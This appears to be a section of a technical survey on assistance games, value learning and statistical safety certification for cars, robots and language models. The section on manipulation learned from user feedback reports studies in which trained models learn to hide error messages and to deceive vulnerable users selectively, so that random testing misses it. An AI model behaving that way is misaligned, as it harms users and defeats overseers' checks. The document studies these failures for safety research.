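An agent can also influence people by controlling what they see. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an assistant that fully shares a person's goals would ever do this. They classify an action as interference if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effects but gave the person more information.

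They find three reasons for the assistant to interfere. The first is that it knows something it can't say. In their example, a user asks for a list of available versions of a software package. The assistant knows which versions will work with the user's other software, but it can only hide entries. Its best policy is to hide the versions that won't work, so that the user picks one that does.

A user who knows this policy learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that if one judges the assistant's whole policy in this way, at least one best pair of policies never involves interference. They also prove that the assistant doesn't need to hide anything if it can tell the user everything it knows, or if it knows nothing the user doesn't.

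The second reason is to find out what the person wants. Suppose a user has to choose between two computers that both lack a powerful graphics processor. The assistant could make one computer appear to have such a processor, watch which the user picks, and use what it learns when it later chooses on the user's behalf. This incentive disappears if the user and the assistant can communicate freely in both directions.

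The third reason is human error. Suppose a user must choose between two settings, one worthless and the other worth either 1 or 7. The full manual shows which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. If the user makes mistakes according to the Boltzmann model with a rationality parameter of 1, their expected payoff is about 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. With the manual, the user makes more mistakes when the difference is small, and this loss outweighs the slight gain when the difference is large.

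A simulation with 30,000 trials per setting measured the trade-off. A person chose one of five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person saw the first number for every product. The assistant saw the second number for some products and could hide products from the person. When the assistant saw none of the second numbers, each extra product it hid lowered the average payoff. Hiding products helped more as the assistant knew more, up to a point.

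Suppose the assistant sees two of its numbers. At one extreme, a person who chooses at random gets 1.0 on average, and hiding all but the most promising product raises this to about 1.21. At the other, a person who always picks the best product they can see gets about 1.33 if the assistant hides nothing, so the same interference would lower their average to about 1.21.

These results make it harder to detect bad behaviour, because hiding information isn't always a sign of bad intentions. They also depend on the assistant correctly judging what the person needs. A user who doesn't know the policy may conclude that the hidden versions don't exist. If the file assistant leaves out folders it considers unimportant when it asks for approval, the user can't object to what happens to those folders. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could show when they have filtered something and let users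 override the filtering.

### Manipulation learned from user feedback

A language model trained on ratings can gain by fooling its raters, unlike the assistants in these games. Lang and colleagues, cited by Emmons and colleagues, showed that this kind of training can reward a model for hiding error messages. By contrast, in one of the assistance games from Emmons and colleagues, the best assistant turns error logging back on so that the user can see whether an installation worked.

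In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on ratings from simulated users, such as a thumbs up, in settings that resembled ordinary use. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

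Such targeting is hard to catch. A tester who samples 50 users at random has a 36% chance of including none of the vulnerable ones, and with 100 users the chance is still 13%. Average satisfaction wouldn't reveal the problem either, since the manipulated users also give good ratings.

The experiment used simulated users and models that are now old, so it doesn't establish how often deployed systems manipulate people. But it is good evidence that rigging doesn't require an agent that plans to change its own values, like the one in Armstrong's example. Training can reinforce manipulation that earns better ratings, even if the model never considers how its values might change.

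### Limits and incentives

A strategyproof method gives labellers no reason to lie, so it can work however clever they are. But it assumes that they care about how the outcome affects them, and a saboteur may lie without any personal gain. A median also offers some protection against sabotage, since it stays within the range of the honest reports as long as fewer than half the labellers lie. If honest labellers are almost evenly divided on a feature, however, a few saboteurs can decide the result.

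Protection against sabotage therefore needs a limit on what the saboteur can reach, such as a cap on the number of corrupt states or the share of dishonest labellers. The inference hypothesis plays the same role for a car facing a deceptive pedestrian. By the mirror-world argument, no amount of evidence can establish such a limit if all of it might be corrupt. The limit has to come from how people build and run the system, for example by controlling who can write to a folder or by giving the system a channel to the user that nobody else can tamper with.

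A limit on tampering is much less reliable against the agent itself, because a more capable agent can reach more of its own sources of evidence. A majority vote among three sources protects the file assistant from a colleague who can alter one of them, but it doesn't help if the assistant itself can alter two and has a reason to. The better defence against the agent, and probably the one to put first, is to remove that reason by making the correct values depend on facts the agent can't change.

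## Whether safety can be certified when inference fails

The guarantee in *Deception Game* requires that the inference hypothesis hold and that the robot have an exact solution of the Isaacs equation. In the 18-dimensional crossing problem, a neural network only approximates the solution, and the car's inference is sometimes wrong. A designer can still simulate the whole system many times, count the failures, and estimate how high the true failure rate could plausibly be.

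### From a count of failures to a bound

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can provide such guarantees without knowledge of how a system works inside. Suppose a designer simulates 19 encounters between a car and a pedestrian and records the smallest gap between them in each. If a twentieth encounter comes from the same source, its gap is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It has a 1 in 20 chance of being the smallest, so with 95% probability it will be no smaller than the smallest of the 19 recorded gaps. This holds however the gaps are distributed and however well the car drives. The only requirement is that the encounters are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

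Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, point out that a probability of this kind is an average over all the sets of encounters the designer might have recorded. In practice the designer has one set and wants a promise based on that. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, provide one. The designer draws N starting states at random, simulates a run from each and counts k failures. If

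Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (N choose i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

then, with confidence at least 1 − β, the true failure rate is at most ε. (Here ε is a failure rate, not the threshold in the inference hypothesis.)

The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if the true rate is exactly ε. When that probability is tiny, the true rate is probably lower. With no failures in 299 runs and ε = 0.01, it is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 0.05, which is why the first section uses 299 runs. If one run fails, the designer needs 473 runs for the same claim. With no failures, reducing β from 0.05 to 0.00001 only raises the number of runs from 299 to 1,146, whereas making ε ten times smaller takes about ten times as many runs.

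Tolerating a few failures can be worthwhile. In Lin and Bansal's example of three cars that have to avoid one another, lowering the certified safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the set of certified starting states by about 45%.

### Hu's certificate

Hu applies this method to the belief-space filter from *Deception Game*. That filter kept the car safe in 94.3% of 1,000 adversarial trials, compared with 77.7% for a filter that ignored beliefs. It avoided a timeout in 99.8% of trials, compared with 37.6% for the other filter.

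To compute the certificate, Hu sampled 20,000 starts from the learned safe set, where the network's safety value was at least 0.1, and set β to 0.00001. The car failed in 438 runs, which certifies a safety level of 97.34%. Raising the minimum safety value to 0.7 increased this to 98.7%. But a higher minimum shrinks the safe set everywhere, including where the car's inference works well. This is wasteful because inference had failed in 338 of the 438 unsafe runs.

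Hu therefore trained a classifier on a million simulated starts to predict whether, throughout the encounter, the person would take only actions the car was guarding against. The starts that pass both this test and the one on the safety value form the trusted inference region. Hu then drew 20,000 starts from that region alone.

| | Whole safe set | Trusted inference region |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 20,000 runs | 438 | 107 |
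| Failures with wrong inference | 338 | 101 |
| Failures with correct inference | 100 | 6 |
| Observed failure rate | 2.19% | 0.54% |
| Certified safety level | 97.34% | 99.21% |

The drawback is that the classifier rejects some starts. On a separate test set, it rejected 4.67% of starts and misclassified 0.92%. Raising the minimum safety value enough to reach the same level of safety would have meant rejecting many more.

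The bound holds even if the classifier makes mistakes, as long as the designer settles on the classifier before drawing the sample. If the classifier let more bad starts through, the failure count would rise and the certified level would fall. Failures with correct inference also fell from 100 to 6, so the classifier probably picks out starts that are difficult in general, which is more than Hu designed it to do.

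When the car rejects a start, it hands control to a human driver or switches to a more cautious filter, and the certificate does not cover what happens next. Suppose the car rejects 4.67% of starts and the cautious filter then fails 22.3% of the time, the same rate as the filter that ignored beliefs. The overall failure rate would be about 1.55%, still below 2.19%, but two thirds of the failures would follow a rejection. The real rate could be higher if the rejected starts are harder than average.

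### One opponent and one source of encounters

The 99.21% figure applies only to starts drawn as Hu drew them and to one opponent with a fixed policy. Hu's certificate therefore can't provide a worst-case guarantee, which would cover every opponent within stated limits, including one who chooses where the encounter begins. Such an opponent might always pick one of the 107 starts that led to failure. Even if no opponent chooses the start, real encounters may begin differently from simulated ones. If no start is more than ten times as common in reality as in the sample, the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.79% to 7.9%.

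Hu accepts that the guarantee covers a distribution, not the worst case, but argues that a highly exploitative opponent is a useful test because less aggressive people should cause no more failures. The earlier experiments support this for ordinary pedestrians but are less reassuring about other adversaries. The same kind of car failed far more often against an adversary that was allowed to violate the inference hypothesis. An adversary could also learn to deceive the car in encounters that begin in states the classifier accepts, because the classifier was also trained on simulated encounters.

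The worst-case proof gives no guarantee once the person acts outside the set of actions the car is guarding against. The certificate has the advantage of including those encounters, so it is more informative about a system whose inference is known to fail occasionally, provided that the simulated failures resemble the real ones.

The certified level of safety is also low by industrial standards. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) aims for less than one dangerous failure per million hours, for a given workplace and distribution of human movement. Hu's bound on the failure rate is 0.79% per ten-second encounter with an adversary, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large. With Hu's β, certifying a failure rate of one in a million encounters would take about 11.5 million runs without a failure.

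Longer interactions are harder to certify. The car checks only at the start whether it is in the trusted region, and the certificate covers the next ten seconds. Hu suggests repeating the check during longer interactions. But if each ten-second stretch had an independent 0.79% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in an hour would be 94%. The car may also reach states that were rare among the sampled starts, or fail the check halfway through a manoeuvre, when it is too late to hand over safely.

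### When people react to the filter

Hu assumes that the actions of the car and the person don't change the distribution of encounters. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, explain why this assumption often fails. Data on pedestrians who cross in front of a slow car don't show how they will behave when the car accelerates. If a designer uses such data to choose a safety margin, the margin changes how the car drives and therefore how people walk, so it may end up wrong.

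Hu's simulation runs already include the filter and the opponent's reactions to it, so the assumption seems to matter most when a designer later changes the filter or puts the car among real people. Hu points to two methods that might help.

Binny and Dixit recalibrate repeatedly. The designer sets a margin, collects new encounters with the car using it, and calculates the next margin from those encounters. Suppose the right margin is 1 metre when the car leaves none, and each metre the car adds makes people half a metre less predictable. Successive margins are then 1, 1.5 and 1.75 metres, approaching 2. If each metre made people 1.2 metres less predictable, the margin would grow without limit. Binny and Dixit prove that the margin settles if a change in it always produces a smaller change in the next one. In simulations with two or three agents, their method improved success rates by up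 to 9.6% over other conformal methods. However, the guarantee they seek applies to the final margin, and people encounter the car before it reaches that margin.

To keep every round safe, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculate how far a change in the car's plan could shift a pedestrian's path, and widen the margin by that much before the car tries the new plan. This requires an upper limit on how strongly people react and a first margin that is already safe, so it brings back some of the worst-case reasoning that conformal prediction was supposed to avoid. Another approach adjusts the margin continually as the robot moves. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) notes that such methods guarantee only that the average safety rate approaches its target in the long run, so a robot could have many early collisions and still meet the target.

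### Deciding what counts as a failure

A designer could try to certify the file assistant in the same way, by simulating 20,000 users and counting those who lose files they wanted. Whether a deletion is a failure depends on what the user wants, which the designer knows in a simulation because they chose each simulated user's preferences. But the simulation includes only preferences that the designer thought of.

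*Value Alignment Verification* (2020) observed that research on assistance games and similar methods aimed to make a machine's values converge to a person's but offered no way to check whether they had. It proposed turning the person's values into a short test that any robot could take. If people can't state their values, the designer has to infer them first, and any mistakes in that inference carry over to the test.

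People can also label failures directly. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) ask a person to watch recordings or simulations of a robot and stop each run when it becomes unsafe. Their system then raises an alarm whenever the robot comes within a set distance of a state where the person stopped a run. Conformal prediction sets this distance so that the system misses at most a chosen share of future failures.

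In one simulated test, where a collision ended the run, a drone crashed in 52% of flights. With 25 crashes to learn from and a permitted miss rate of 20%, the chance of a crash without warning was at most 0.2 × 0.52, or about 10%. The drone then flew 50 times with the warning system without a collision. With only 25 examples, though, the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee is 1 in 26. The guarantee also depends on the robot's policy and the set of unsafe states staying fixed. Labelling would be harder for the file assistant, because a user may not notice for months that a file is missing.

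The closest attempt to certify a model trained on human preferences is by Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They use people's comparisons of answers to train one model that scores helpfulness and another that scores harm. They then train a language model to be helpful while keeping its estimated harm low, and test it on prompts they had set aside. The procedure returns the model only if

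average harm score + t × s/√m ≤ limit

where m is the number of test prompts, s is the standard deviation of the scores, and t depends on the required confidence. Otherwise it returns no model. If the average score is approximately normally distributed and future prompts resemble the test prompts, the chance of returning a model whose true average exceeds the limit is at most a chosen δ.

With δ = 0.1, Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times on a small model and never got an unsafe model. Thirty successes are just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

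The certified quantity is also a weak measure of safety. It is an average, so ninety-nine answers with a harm score of −1 and one with a score of 99 would meet a limit of zero. The scores come from a model that has learned from people's judgements, and if that model leaves out something people care about, a valid certificate can still permit serious harm. *C-SafeGen* (2026) calculates an upper limit on a language model's safety risk, partly from the binomial distribution, but such a limit also depends on how the designer identifies unsafe output.

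### Choosing the users

The certificate also needs a distribution of users, and an average over them can hide failures concentrated in a small group. A failure rate of 1% could mean that the assistant fails half the time for 2% of users and never for anyone else. The models that Williams and Carroll trained failed in a similar way, manipulating only the vulnerable 2% of users. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) acknowledges that average guarantees may not be enough in many practical cases. A designer could certify each group separately, but would have to know what the groups are and find enough people in each.

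According to *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a designer can't treat the steps of a language-model agent as independent samples, because each step depends on what came before. The designer can instead count a whole interaction with one user as a single sample, as Hu does with encounters. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this for robots that ask for help, and judges each threshold for asking by whether whole tasks succeed. A new version of the model still requires new data, because its failure rate may differ.

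Users change too. Chittepu and colleagues warn that their guarantee could weaken because people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. For robots, *When Environments Shift* (2026) proposes measuring something observable, such as traffic density, and generating synthetic data to match. It is much less clear what a designer could measure to detect a change in users' preferences.

### Testing when to trust the inference

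Hu could label every training example for the classifier because the simulator recorded the person's actions and the set the car was guarding against. A value learner needs a comparable test for its beliefs about preferences. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) built one for a robot arm in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. In one example, a user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and the robot doesn't know whether the user is left-handed.

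The robot generates ten possible actions, predicts their outcomes and describes them in words. A vision-language model lists what the user might mean and assigns a probability to each option, including "none of the above". The robot keeps every option above a certain probability. If one action remains, the robot takes it. If several options remain, it asks the user, and if only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movements.

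Yuan and colleagues used conformal prediction to set the cut-off. For each of 80 practice tasks, they found the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct option at any step. They then chose the cut-off so that the robot would keep all the correct options in at least 85% of new cases. The method reached this target in simulation and with a real robot arm. Asking questions also raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points.

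This is a practical form of deference, because the robot asks when the model's past errors show that its confidence isn't good enough. But an 85% guarantee allows an error in about one case in seven, which may be acceptable for sorting cups but not for deleting files. A 99% guarantee would need at least 99 practice tasks and would probably lead to many more questions. The test also had only 40 cases, so if the robot kept the right options in 34 of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 94%. The guarantee covers only instructions like those in the practice tasks, so the robot may fail to ask when a user has an unusual preference.

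### A learner that changes its own behaviour

A value learner is supposed to act differently as it learns, which can invalidate a certificate based on its earlier behaviour. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) offers a conformal guarantee for learning from a fixed set of preferences, and leaves learning from new ones as they arrive to future work. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make some progress on this problem. An agent doesn't know how the world will respond to its actions, but it does know exactly how its new policy differs from its old one. It can therefore reweight its past experience:

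E[harm under new policy] = E[(new probability ÷ old probability) × harm], averaged under the old policy

Suppose the file assistant deletes 2% of the folders it looks at and half of those deletions are unwanted, so its harm rate is 1%. A new policy would delete every kind of folder five times as often, so its estimated harm rate is 5%. If users will tolerate 3%, the assistant can limit the ratio of new to old deletion probabilities to 3 and delete 6% of folders. Prinster and colleagues start from the safe policy and loosen this limit step by step, allowing for the limited amount of data. This avoids the bias of trying many policies and choosing the boldest one that happens to look safe. Their guarantee limits the average harm from the first use of the new policy.

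The method needs a safe policy to start from and an environment that doesn't change. The environment would change if, for example, users stopped checking the assistant's work because it had been reliable. The limit on the ratio also means the agent can never take an action that its safe policy has zero probability of taking. An assistant whose safe policy never deletes files could not delete one, however sure it became that the user wanted the file gone.
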